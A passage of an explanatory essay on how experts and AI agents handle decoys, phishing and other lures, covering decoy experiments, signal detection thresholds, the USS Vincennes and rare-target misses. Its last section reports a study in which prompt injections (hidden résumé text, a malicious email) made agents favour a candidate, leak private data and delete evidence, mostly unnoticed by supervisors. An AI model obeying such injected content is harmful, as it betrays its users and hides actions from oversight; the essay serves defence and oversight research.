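Experimental tests of Heuer's method have been disappointing. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) tested it on 24 professionals, half of whom had worked in intelligence. The method reduced the tendency to favour evidence for one's existing view, but only among those without intelligence experience. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts newly trained in the method with untrained colleagues. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probability judgments were slightly less accurate. Averaging several analysts' judgments was a far better way to improve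 accuracy. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found that trained analysts skipped some of the method's steps.

These experiments don't settle whether the method helps against deception, because nobody in them was planting evidence. Mandel and colleagues, for instance, asked analysts to judge which of four fictional tribes a person belonged to. The method may still help by making people write down "someone wants me to think this" as a possibility, the step Wash's interviewees found hardest. There is little reason to trust it to estimate how likely that possibility is.

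### What happens when experts know there may be decoys

*The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, tested whether a warning about deception helps red-teamers, professionals whom organisations hire to attack their own computer systems and find the weaknesses. The experiment controlled both whether the network contained decoys and whether the participants heard about deception.

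Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) report the main results in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*. They analysed data from 123 of the experiment's 139 participants. Each person spent a day attacking an identical copy of a network with 50 real computers. For about half of them, the network also contained 50 decoys. The decoys answered scans (automatic checks of which computers are there and what they run) almost exactly as real computers would, but every attempt to break into one failed. In both groups, the researchers warned about half the participants that there might be deception on the network, but didn't mention decoys.

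Only one participant, S116, correctly identified any decoy. S116 had received the warning, and also mistook several real computers for decoys. "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot," S116 wrote. S116 had a lower threshold for suspecting a machine but was poor at telling decoys from real computers.

The participants avoided decoys no better than chance. Where decoys were present, they made up half the network, and 52% of the commands that contained a computer's address contained a decoy's. This is an imperfect measure of how well participants could tell decoys from real computers, because some kept retrying attacks that had failed, but it doesn't suggest that experience helped them choose targets.

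The warning changed what participants did, but its effects were mixed. Those who received it took an average of 175 minutes to aim their main attack tool at a real computer, compared with 129 minutes for the others. The difference just misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.072), so it is plausible but not established that the warning slowed them down. On the networks with decoys, warned participants made contact with a decoy sooner, after about 12 minutes instead of 21. The researchers think they were hunting for the deception, and participant S116 admitted wasting a lot of time looking for it.

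The clearest result comes from combining decoys with a warning about possible deception. The researchers counted how often each person attacked a real computer using EternalBlue, a well-known Windows flaw they had left open on several machines. Without decoys, people averaged 3.9 attacks if they got no warning and 3.8 if they did. With decoys, the average fell to 2.9 without the warning and 0.9 with it. The warned intruders did worse against the deception, although knowing it was possible might be expected to help them.

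Of the 30 people who faced decoys without a warning, 22 tried to log in to at least one, compared with 11 of the 30 who were warned. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues interpret this as lost progress, since people who get less far into an attack have fewer chances to log in to anything. The data are also consistent with useful caution, since a sensibly wary intruder would scan widely but hesitate to log in to a machine that might be a decoy.

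Participants who met decoys without a warning knew that something was wrong, because attacks that should have worked kept failing. In earlier pilot studies, people in this position questioned their tools and their own skill before they questioned the network. One Tularosa participant still believed at the end of the day that several of the machines had been vulnerable, and called the results "extremely frustrating". *The Moonraker Study*, by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, found similar confusion and surprise among computer specialists facing deception that was built into the computers themselves and stopped them from completing their task. This confusion resembles the discomfort Wash's email readers felt before they thought of phishing.

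The warning supplied the missing explanation, but some participants then applied it to everything. One who was warned but faced no decoys reported that the network was "filled with deception" and that they had spent most of the day on false trails. On average, though, a warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect. The researchers suggest that their simulated network was too tidy, and that a real one, with its forgotten machines and human mistakes, would contain many more harmless oddities for a nervous intruder to suspect.

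All of this happened in an exercise where participants faced no penalty for getting caught and had one day for work that usually takes a week or more. Real intruders would have more time and more reason to be careful.

### When a target looks too good

In *'It's Not Paranoia If They're Really After You'*, Reeves and Ashenden used a naturalistic decision-making approach to study how security professionals think about decoys. Ten men who worked mostly in offensive security examined a map of a simulated company network with 972 accounts, computers and groups. Each planned a route from a few accounts an intruder had already taken over to the group that controls the whole network, and explained it aloud. The researchers then falsely told them that some points on the map were decoys and asked them to plan again.

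One participant had been pleased to find an account called "T0 DEFAULT ADMIN USER" within reach. After hearing about decoys, he thought the name might be "awfully tempting" to someone like him and was inclined to avoid the account. The account hadn't changed, but he had started to ask who would want him to find it, as the successful auditors did with a suspicious figure.

Another participant, like Bob, checks evidence from outside the system. If an account seems to belong to an administrator and offers an attractive route to full control, he looks for that person on LinkedIn. He treats a missing profile as "an alarm bell". Defenders could create a matching fake profile, but he thought few would bother. Others mentioned signs inside the system, such as an account description that is a bit too well written.

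Four of the ten participants couldn't give a specific route after hearing about the decoys. The other six participants' routes grew from an average of 6.7 steps to 7.7, but with so few people this could easily be chance. The researchers also used an algorithm to work out where a defender should have put decoys, and compared its choices with the planned routes. It took six decoys to catch every route before the announcement and six afterwards. The participants therefore became more anxious and hesitant, and may have planned longer routes, but did not clearly become harder to catch. However, they were only planning and couldn't probe the network and learn from what happened.

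The participants disagreed about how worried a real attacker would be. One pointed out that absurdly careless setups do occur in real companies, so an easy target may be genuine. He expected many attackers to assume there were no decoys and carry on. That assumption is usually right if few companies use decoys.

Base-rate neglect is psychologists' term for judging by striking evidence and ignoring how common something is. Medical tests are the standard example. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 women have breast cancer, and a test detects 8 of them but also gives a false alarm for about 95 of the 990 healthy women. Only 8 of the about 103 women who test positive have cancer, but most people guess a far higher share because a positive result seems so telling.

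Bhat, Gutzwiller and colleagues, in *Exploiting Base Rate Neglect to Disrupt and Distract Cyber Attackers*, tried to use this bias against 33 red-teamers and other skilled hackers. Each attacked a small network twice and could see two recently updated servers. One ran fairly recent software with a known weakness, and the other ran outdated software. The researchers reasoned that the outdated software was so unlikely on an up-to-date Windows server that an expert should treat it as a lure. In one session, the server with the outdated software also held about 20 files that resembled the ones participants were trying to steal.

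With those files in place, participants interacted with the out-of-place server a median of 104 times, compared with 40 without them. They also took more worthless files. But they stole just as many of the real target files, so the lure took up their effort and increased their exposure without protecting what the defenders cared about. Participants did fairly well on a questionnaire about base rates, averaging 78 out of 100, but their scores didn't predict who would fall for the lure.

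Base-rate neglect probably doesn't explain the result. Both sessions included the odd server and differed in the tempting files, so the experiment mainly shows that people search longer where they find something that looks valuable. Bhat and colleagues later asked 23 participants how many of 1,000 up-to-date Windows servers would run each program. The median answers for the old programs were 20 and 50, which confirmed that they seemed rare. But the median for one of the programs on the supposedly ordinary servers was 10, so in that version of the test the participants thought the "normal" software was the rarer of the two.

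Rarity isn't enough to identify a lure. Old software on a new server is unusual, but so are decoys, and an intruder has to judge whether this server is more likely to be real or a decoy. A red-teamer in a one-hour exercise also has little to lose by trying both ways in, so some of what the researchers count as bias may have been thoroughness.

Experience with decoys helps less when the opponent is learning too. In *Evaluating Models of Human Adversarial Behavior Against Defense Algorithms*, Gutierrez, Černý and colleagues had 304 members of the public play a simple game. In each of 50 rounds, players chose one of five computers to attack, some of which were decoys. When the defender always used the same two computers as decoys, players soon learned to avoid them and averaged 612 points out of 750. When an algorithm moved the decoys based on where it had caught the player before, players averaged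 173. Those players kept switching targets to the end, and most never worked out what the defender was doing.

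## How do experts weigh thoroughness against caution?

To balance thoroughness against caution, experts look for checks that are easy and safe enough to make often, and they decide in advance how long to carry on without an answer. They rarely choose one level of suspicion and keep to it.

### Speed, thoroughness and exposure

People divide limited time between preparing an action and carrying it out, so they can't maximise both thoroughness and efficiency. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel calls this the efficiency–thoroughness trade-off in *The ETTO Principle* (2013). People may run out of time to act if they prepare for too long, or do the wrong thing if they prepare too little. Work fails without at least a little of both thoroughness and efficiency.

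People save time with shortcuts such as "normally OK, no need to check". In one of Hollnagel's examples, air traffic controllers drop part of the standard wording when they talk to arriving planes. With 50 arrivals an hour and 14 transmissions for each, saving one second per transmission frees more than 11 minutes of radio time every hour. In another, a saw operator pushed boards past the blade with his fingers instead of the stick provided. He did this about 20 times a day for three months before he lost a thumb. Hollnagel argues that successes and accidents come from the same kind of shortcut, and that people demand thoroughness only after a shortcut goes wrong.

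In this scheme, safety and thoroughness go together, because extra care makes work slower and safer. That is true of the saw, but checking a lure can be dangerous. According to *Email fraud*, a study of who falls for phishing, opening an email carries some risk if its images download automatically, clicking its link carries more, and entering personal details on the linked page carries more still. Someone who keeps going to find out whether the email is genuine takes on more risk at each step.

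Caution is therefore a third demand, separate from speed and thoroughness. Caution and thoroughness sometimes require the same action, such as confirming a new account number before paying an invoice. They can also conflict, as when the agent with the failing backup has to decide whether to try the logins it has found.

In a passage from his book on the trade-off, quoted by mamund (2014), Hollnagel argues that machines can't make the trade-off unless someone designs it into them, and that they then follow an algorithm, whereas people use rules of thumb. Agents built on language models don't fit this division well, because much of their trade-off comes from training, not from a written rule. But we can still work out what a good rule would be.

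### How much evidence is enough?

Signal detection theory gives an exact answer under simple assumptions. In the standard version, set out in Landy's *Signal Detection Theory*, a judge reduces all the evidence about an item to a single number, x, which is how suspicious the item looks. Genuine items have an average x of 0 and lures have a higher average, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two averages, d′, measures how well the judge can tell lures from genuine items. When d′ is 2, the average lure looks more suspicious than about 98% of genuine items, but the curves still overlap.

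The judge treats every item above some threshold as a lure. To find the best threshold, compare the expected costs of the two choices for a given item. Trusting it costs the probability that it is a lure times the cost of a miss, which means trusting a lure. Rejecting it costs the probability that it is genuine times the cost of a false alarm. Rejecting is cheaper when the item's level of suspiciousness is more than β times as likely to come from a lure as from a genuine item, where p is the base rate and

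β = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss)

With these bell curves, a level of suspiciousness x is e^(d′x − d′²/2) times as likely to come from a lure as from a genuine item. Setting that equal to β and solving for x gives the best threshold:

x* = ln β/d′ + d′/2

If lures are as common as genuine items and both mistakes do equal harm, β is 1 and the best threshold lies halfway between the two averages. The threshold rises when lures are rarer and falls when misses do more harm. Landy points out that these effects oppose each other in airport baggage screening, since bombs are very rare but missing one could destroy a plane.

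People usually move their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough. *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* (Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024) reports that people in experiments adjust too little when the rewards for the two answers differ. They do better when the base rate changes, but often still adjust too little.

### A thousand items

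Suppose an agent handles 1,000 items, of which 10 are lures. Its d′ is 2, which someone would have to estimate by testing the agent. Trusting a lure does 200 units of harm, and rejecting a genuine item does 1.

Then β is 99 × 1/200, or 0.495, and the best threshold is about 0.65. At that threshold the agent catches about 9.1 of the 10 lures and rejects about 256 of the 990 genuine items. The average loss is about 432, with about 176 from missed lures and 256 from false alarms. The loss would be 2,000 if the agent trusted everything and 990 if it rejected everything.

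This is the best the agent can do if it can only trust or reject, but few companies would tolerate it. The agent rejects a quarter of its legitimate work, and about 97% of what it rejects is legitimate.

Responding to every alarm can be sensible even when most of them are false. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) gives the example of someone who hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away burns 100 calories, and staying when there is a lion does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. Running is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 100/10,000, or 1%. When the chance is just over 1%, about 99 in 100 runs will be needless.

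Running away works here because it protects completely and its downside is small compared with the danger. Rejecting an item also protects the agent completely, but it leaves work undone.

### What a cheap check changes

Now suppose the agent can check any item for 0.2, for example by looking up a supplier's account number in the company's own records, and that the check is always right. Under Nesse's rule, a check is worthwhile when the chance of a lure is above 0.2/200, or 0.1%.

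That puts the threshold for checking at about −0.16, so the agent checks even some items that look slightly less suspicious than the average genuine one. It checks about 566 items, which costs 113. On average it leaves 0.16 lures unchecked, which adds another 31, for a total cost of about 144.

| Policy | Lures trusted | Genuine items rejected | Items checked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust everything | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
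| Reject everything | 0 | 990 | 0 | 990 |
| Reject above the best threshold | 0.9 | 256 | 0 | 432 |
| Check everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Check above the best threshold | 0.16 | 0 | 566 | 144 |

With the check, the agent suspects more than twice as many items as before and still completes all the genuine work. Safe checks that take little effort let it be more suspicious without being less thorough.

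Checking every item costs less than half as much as the best policy without checks, and it requires no skill at spotting lures. If the agent uses its ability to spot lures to decide which items to leave unchecked, it saves another 56. In this example, giving the agent a good way to check helps more than fine-tuning its suspicion. A check must cost less than wrongly rejecting a genuine item, because otherwise the agent would do better to reject doubtful items outright.

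### When the assumptions fail

The figure of 144 depends on a check that always works. Under the same policy, it rises to about 341 if the check passes one lure in ten as genuine. It also rises to about 341 if the check always gives the right answer but sets off the trap one time in ten, which could happen if the agent tests suspicious links by opening them. The agent can reduce this to about 252 by rejecting the 52 or so most suspicious items without checking them. With an imperfect check, the agent therefore needs one threshold of suspicion for checking an item and a higher one for refusing it. If checking a lure always does as much harm as trusting it, as trying a planted login might, the check is useless.

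The calculation also assumes that the agent knows how large the losses are. If its figures are wrong, the calculated threshold can do worse than trusting everything or rejecting everything. Suppose the agent can't check and uses the threshold of 0.65. If the true loss from a miss is 20, the agent loses about 273, whereas it would lose only 200 by trusting everything. If the true loss is 2,000, the agent loses about 2,020, more than twice what it would lose by rejecting everything.

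The penalty for a mistake often varies from case to case. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) shows that the best threshold for an average penalty is not the average of the best thresholds for each penalty. For instance, if a miss is equally likely to carry a penalty of 20 or 380, the best threshold is 0.65, the same as for a fixed penalty of 200. Averaging the best thresholds for 20 and 380 would give about 1.06, which is too trusting. An agent that is unsure how bad a mistake would be should average the possible penalties, so a small chance of disaster should count heavily.

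Finally, the formula treats the base rate and d′ as fixed, but a deceiver can change both. *Evaluating Synthetic Cyber Deception Strategies Under Uncertainty via Game Theory Approach* models a defender who chooses how many decoys to deploy and how good to make them. If better decoys reduce the agent's d′ from 2 to 1, its cost without checks rises from 432 to about 981. Adjusting the threshold for them lowers the cost only to about 804.

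With a reliable check, the cost rises only from 144 to about 198 if the agent adjusts and checks nearly everything. The agent can always keep the cost to 200 or less, however convincing the lures become. But this works only while the deceiver can't influence the check. Asking colleagues, as Bob did about the fake IT email, meets that condition.

### Time limits and ways back

Experts don't calculate thresholds while they work, but some of their habits have a similar effect. One wildland firefighter told interviewers about setting "an egg timer in my mind" when things go more slowly than expected. The firefighter gives the situation a little longer and withdraws if it keeps getting worse.

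A surgeon removing a gallbladder through small incisions described a similar limit. The danger in this operation is injuring a structure after mistaking it for another. The team would switch to open surgery if they hadn't positively identified the duct leading from the gallbladder within another five minutes. Open surgery requires a larger cut but lets the surgeon see and feel the anatomy directly.

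A time limit lets an expert be thorough, but not indefinitely. Because the expert sets the limit in advance, it also makes it harder to explain away one bad sign after another. The surgeon's rule is stricter than the firefighter's. The firefighter leaves if conditions get worse, but the surgeon changes method unless something has confirmed that it is safe to go on. The surgeon still removes the gallbladder, but switches to open surgery to do it, much like using a more demanding check when an easier one hasn't given an answer.

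Experts also try to make sure they can retreat. Wildland firefighters pick out safety zones in advance, such as roads or burned ground, so that they can work close to a fire and still reach safety. Retreating has its own risks, since a crew that moves to a safe area may lose radio contact.

An agent can likewise look for information in ways that it can undo or that change nothing. The agent repairing the backup could check when someone created the password file, or run the backup again in an empty test folder. But it can't fully undo trying one of the logins, even by logging out immediately, because the attempt may have set off an alarm or sent data to an attacker's server.

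Asking a colleague is often the best check, as long as the colleague knows something the worker doesn't. The nurse who distrusted her test strips asked a laboratory worker for a blood test that didn't depend on them. But questions take up other people's time, and an agent that asked its employer about 566 of every 1,000 items would probably soon get careless answers. It makes more sense for an agent to do most of its checks itself and save its questions for cases where a mistake would be serious.

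### The USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The airliner flew towards the ship. About seven minutes later the ship's crew shot it down, killing some 290 people. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. Much of what follows comes from his report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), and from the endorsements that senior officers attached to it.

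The crew had reason to be suspicious. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around the July 4 holiday. The aircraft didn't answer repeated radio warnings, probably because its pilot was busy with the climb and wasn't listening to the emergency frequency. An operator on the ship also picked up a military identification signal and attributed it to the aircraft. Fogarty concluded that the signal could have come from a military plane on the ground, because the operator's equipment was still set to the area around the airport.

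The Navy had also become less willing to risk a miss after an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked another American ship, the USS Stark, in May 1987. Revised rules emphasised that commanders didn't have to wait to be shot at, which in effect lowered the threshold for treating an aircraft as hostile. This was an understandable response to the attack, but it didn't help crews tell fighters from airliners, and in a busy civilian air corridor a false alarm could be as terrible as a miss.

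The ship's captain, Will Rogers, had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but he waited because his crew had detected no radar signals from it. The delay gave the crew time to check, but they didn't use it well. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, an operator began to report that it was descending, as an attacking plane might, when it was actually climbing.

The officer who advised Rogers on air threats could have seen this by glancing at the console in front of him. He trusted the operator and passed the report on to Rogers, who was concentrating on the gunboats and trusted him. "Has been checked by someone else" is one of the shortcuts Hollnagel lists. Three other crew members also believed the plane was descending, but the inquiry couldn't establish whether they had reached that conclusion independently. If they had only heard the same reports, asking them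 would have been a poor check.

On HMS Gloucester, Michael Riley waited to fire until he had the unknown object's altitude from another radar, whereas the crew of the Vincennes already had their own target's altitude on their screens.

The senior officers disagreed about how much it would have mattered. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the altitude was unlikely to have settled the question, since a plane at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's own data. All three considered the decision reasonable, given what Rogers had been told and that he had known about the aircraft for less than four minutes.

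Crowe's argument about altitude is weak because it would apply to almost any airliner that flew towards the ship without answering. He also pointed out that an attacker might fly in a civilian corridor or send a civilian identification code as a disguise, and the inquiry noted that F-14s can fly with their radar off. These points are all true, but together they left the airliner with almost no way to look innocent except to answer the radio or turn away. The crew needed to weigh them against how common airliners were. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the air traffic centre in neighbouring Oman in a single week that July.

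Navy medical specialists suggested that the operator who reported the descent had experienced "scenario fulfillment". Once he was convinced that the aircraft was an F-14, he may have unconsciously distorted what he saw to fit that belief. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe repeated the mistake after the attack, initially telling the public that the plane had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. One crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the recordings showed the airliner at that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

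The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which Kahneman and Klein describe in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. The large screens that Rogers was watching couldn't show a plane's altitude as it changed, so Crowe also made a more modest recommendation, that the Navy look into adding a label showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

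## When is an expert's suspicion reliable?

An expert's suspicion is reliable when the warning signs in their work are regular and they have had enough practice, with clear and prompt feedback, to learn them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Klein reached this conclusion in 2009, after trying for several years to settle an argument, and they disagreed far less than they had expected. Klein had spent much of his career studying people like the fire lieutenant, while Kahneman had spent much of his showing how often confident judgments are wrong.

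### Two views of intuition

Kahneman's tradition, called heuristics and biases, studies mental shortcuts and the errors they cause. It grew partly out of a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl, who reviewed about 20 studies comparing forecasts by professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts from simple statistical formulas. The formulas used only some of the information the clinicians had, but they were more accurate in almost every study.

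Kahneman read the book in 1955 while he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt he got to know each candidate and could tell how well they would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He later called this feeling the illusion of validity.

Researchers in the two traditions also hold experts to different standards. Klein's colleagues compare experts with other people in the same job, and often ask co-workers who is best. Kahneman's colleagues compare experts with the best possible use of the same information. An experienced clinician can be better than a beginner and worse than a formula, so both groups can be right about the same person.

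Kahneman and Klein agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition. A nurse recognises a sick baby much as anyone recognises that a friend is tired. This works only if sick babies look different and the nurse has seen enough of them. Share prices fail this test because they would already reflect any public information that could predict them. The signs can be uncertain, though. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a regular environment because good players reliably find better bets, even though they lose many hands.

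People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. One early 20th-century doctor often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. Each new case seemed to prove him right. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments with misleading feedback "wicked".

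People can't tell from how an intuition feels whether it comes from skill. Confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, even when it is poor or repetitive. This is especially dangerous with deception, because a deceiver can make all the details agree, as in the fake IT email that reassured Alice.

Kahneman and Klein still have different hunches about how often experts' intuitions fail, and they disagree about replacing experts with formulas. In a review of 136 studies, formulas were clearly better than clinicians in 63, about equal in 65 and worse in 8. Both men agree that formulas do well when the signs are weak, largely because a formula applies the same rule every time. When organisations struggle to use formulas, Kahneman tends to see an obstacle to overcome, while Klein tends to see a reason for doubt. Klein's doubt is more persuasive for lures, since both men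 accept that changing conditions can make a formula obsolete, and a deceiver can change them on purpose.

### What people learn from lures

Fraudsters who learn that people look for typos can fix the spelling in their lures, but signs that the fraud depends on are harder to remove. For example, a fake invoice needs an account number that the real supplier never gave, because the money has to go to the fraudster. People can learn to look for signs like this, although genuine suppliers change banks too.

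Getting useful feedback is harder. An employee who pays a genuine invoice hears nothing more about it. If the invoice was fake, they also hear nothing until the real supplier asks for the money, which took a week in the MacEwan University fraud. If the employee refuses to pay, a genuine supplier will probably complain, but a fraudster may try someone else. Employees therefore hear about their false alarms sooner than the frauds they missed, which teaches them to be more trusting. Someone who deletes odd emails without telling anyone may not even hear about the false alarms, and can go on believing that every email they deleted was a fraud.

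Poker players face a similar problem, because a player who folds usually doesn't see the other player's cards. But enough hands end with the cards on the table for players to learn how often their opponents bluff, whereas few employees ever find out whether their suspicions were right.

Of the work described in the previous sections, reading email probably comes closest to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions. People read thousands of genuine emails and learn what normal ones look like, so their sense that an email is odd should be fairly reliable. Their judgment that an email is fraudulent is less reliable, because they see few confirmed examples of fraud. An employer can improve that judgment by telling everyone who reports an email whether it was fraudulent.

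Auditors looking for fraud are worse off, since they see few cases and may never learn of the ones they miss. Kahneman and Klein suggest that auditors are skilled with hard data, such as the money customers owe, but may be much less skilled with signs of fraud. Their only source for this is a personal communication from the psychologist James Shanteau, but the claim fits Johnson and colleagues' experiment, in which many auditors failed. Johnson and colleagues proposed that the few who succeeded drew on everyday experience of deception. That would make them unusual, because Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* (2015) reports that superior performance in one field rarely carries over to another.

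Red-teamers get quick feedback on most of their work, because an attack either gets them into a computer or doesn't. They get much less feedback about decoys. In the Tularosa experiment, an attack could fail because of a decoy, a faulty tool or the red-teamer's own mistake, and nobody told them which. Years of breaking into real computers would have given them little chance to learn to recognize decoys.

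### Why people miss rare lures

People who know the signs can still miss a lure because lures are rare. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2005 with visual search experiments, in which people look for a target among similar objects. When targets became rarer, people missed a larger share of them. According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), making targets rarer can by itself raise the miss rate from 10% to between 30 and 40%.

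Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications between searches in which about half the displays contained a target and searches in which at most 30% did. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by 1.80 on a standard scale of effect size, a very large shift. Rarity had no reliable effect on their ability to tell displays with a target from those without. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, which may mean that journals favoured striking results, so the true shift could be smaller.

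A higher threshold is partly sensible when targets are rare, but it becomes dangerous when a miss would do great harm.

Feedback after every search made the shift larger. The researchers suggest that when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. This complicates the advice to give people prompt feedback. An employee who gets feedback on 1,000 invoices, of which 990 are genuine, will mostly learn that invoices are genuine, and needs to see plenty of fakes to learn what they look like.

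Without feedback, people can drift the other way. In some experiments, people sorting items into categories broadened a category as real examples of it became rarer. An employee who rarely encounters fraud might likewise start to see it in harmless oddities. But this drift has not appeared reliably in visual search.

Professional experience doesn't seem to protect people from the effect of rarity. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices, and Godwin (2009) found the effect in working airport screeners. The best evidence from real work comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. They added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later examined all 100 in one session and missed a much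 smaller share of the cancers than the hospital's radiologists had during normal work. The images were identical, so differences in difficulty can't explain the result. However, doctors may also look harder when they know they are in a study.

The effect can be very large for the rarest targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of banned item. Players missed 8% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 73% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

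In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) found a pattern with email that matches the visual search findings. Participants did simulated office work that involved 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Each attack was significantly more likely to succeed in the 1% condition. Someone in that condition would have met only about three attacks, so any one person's results are weak evidence, and the finding depends on comparing the groups.

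Sawyer and Hancock call this a prevalence paradox, because a better spam filter makes people worse at catching the attacks that get past it. The filter can still be well worth having. If someone receives three attacks in 300 emails and falls for all of them, that is still fewer than the six they would fall for if they received 60 attacks and missed one in ten.

### Practising on planted targets

Making people take more care hasn't solved the problem of missed rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses, such as forcing people to answer more slowly or having two people search together. Only adding short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms.

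A similar method helped newly trained airport screeners. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that they searched several sets of bags. Banned objects were rare in most of the sets. The screeners did better on a set with many banned objects, and the improvement lasted into the next set, where the objects were rare again.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Participants looked for a letter T among shapes like the letter L, and a T appeared in 10% of the searches. Adding 50 test searches with feedback, all containing a T, to 250 ordinary searches helped people find more of the Ts in the ordinary searches. False alarms stayed at about 2% or lower, so people had become better at finding targets, not just more willing to report them.

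The improvement depended on the practice targets resembling the real ones. When people looked for both a T and an O, practice helped mainly with whichever letter appeared more often in the test searches. Many countries already require similar practice at airports, where a computer adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

Mock phishing emails are the office equivalent, and they probably have the same weakness. Staff who practise on fake parcel notices may get better at spotting those but still miss a fake invoice. In *Beyond the Click*, Dawkins and Haney describe the value of such exercises as hotly debated. Marketplace's *Why cybersecurity training isn’t enough to stop phishing hacks* (2025) reports a study of nearly 20,000 workers at UC San Diego Health in which security training made little difference. Ariana Mirian, one of the researchers, argues for systems that make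 up for human error.

### More suspicious, but no better at judging

Training can also make people more suspicious without making them better at telling lies from truth. In *He's guilty!*, Meissner and Kassin (2002) compared experienced police investigators with college students, only some of whom had received training. Neither training nor experience improved people's ability to tell lies from truth, but both appeared to make them readier to judge that someone was lying.

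For *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) recorded ten prison inmates confessing to crimes. Half of the confessions were true and half were invented. Students were generally more accurate than police investigators at telling which were which, but the investigators were more confident and more inclined to believe the inmates were guilty.

Most confessions that investigators hear at work may well be true, so a readiness to believe them that suits the job could look like bias in an experiment where half are false. A second experiment partly supports this explanation. When the researchers told participants that half the confessions were false, the investigators no longer leaned towards guilt, but they were no more accurate at telling true confessions from false ones and no less confident.

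Police interviews also give poor feedback. If an innocent person confesses and a court convicts them, the investigator may see the conviction as proof of good judgment, much as the doctor saw each new case of typhoid as proof of his.

Other training, such as the lessons on manipulation techniques, has improved discrimination. Crandall's list of infection signs for nurses also had a sound basis, because tests eventually show which babies are infected. She and a colleague confirmed the signs with nurses at a second hospital before turning them into a course. Interrogators have no comparable test for lies, so their courses can more easily teach signs that don't work.

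### People supervising compromised agents

Technical experts may be no better than other people at noticing that an attacker has taken control of their AI agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people each complete three tasks with an agent's help, and arranged an attack on the agent in every task. In one task, hidden text in a résumé made the agent favour a particular job candidate. In another, a malicious email made the agent send out private information and delete the evidence.

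Some participants saw a general warning once at the start. Others saw a small reminder beside every answer, or an alert that interrupted them when the agent produced something suspicious. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted "unsure" as a yes. The table shows how often they noticed something.

| Type of warning | IT professionals | Other participants | Everyone |
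|---|---|---|---|
| Once at the start | 6.8% | 9.6% | 8.6% |
| Beside every answer | 18.4% | 21.5% | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | 22.2% | 26.5% | 25.0% |

The professionals did slightly worse than the others with every type of warning, and they also did worse in two tasks about computer code. In one of these tasks, the agent recommended a malicious software package, and none of the professionals noticed anything, compared with 8.1% of the others.

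Li and colleagues call this the "expert's paradox". They think the professionals used their knowledge to judge the quality of the agent's work and assumed the agent was working for them. Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest a similar explanation. Programmers find out quickly whether code runs, but they have had almost no practice with agents that someone has turned against them, so being good at programming doesn't necessarily make them good at spotting one.

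The results don't firmly establish the paradox that technical expertise hurt, though they give no reason to think it helped. The table's first row compares 69 professionals with 114 other people, and a gap of about three percentage points between groups of that size could easily be due to chance. The paper is also inconsistent about how many people received the initial warning, giving 101 in one passage and 183 in another.

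Every task contained an attack, so the higher figures for the reminders and alerts could reflect a better ability to tell attacks from harmless cases or just a greater readiness to say that something seemed odd.

Confidence did not predict who noticed problems here either. People who felt sure they could spot problems with AI noticed something 8.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for less confident people, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who trusted the agent's answers less during the task noticed more, but that may be because they had already seen something wrong.

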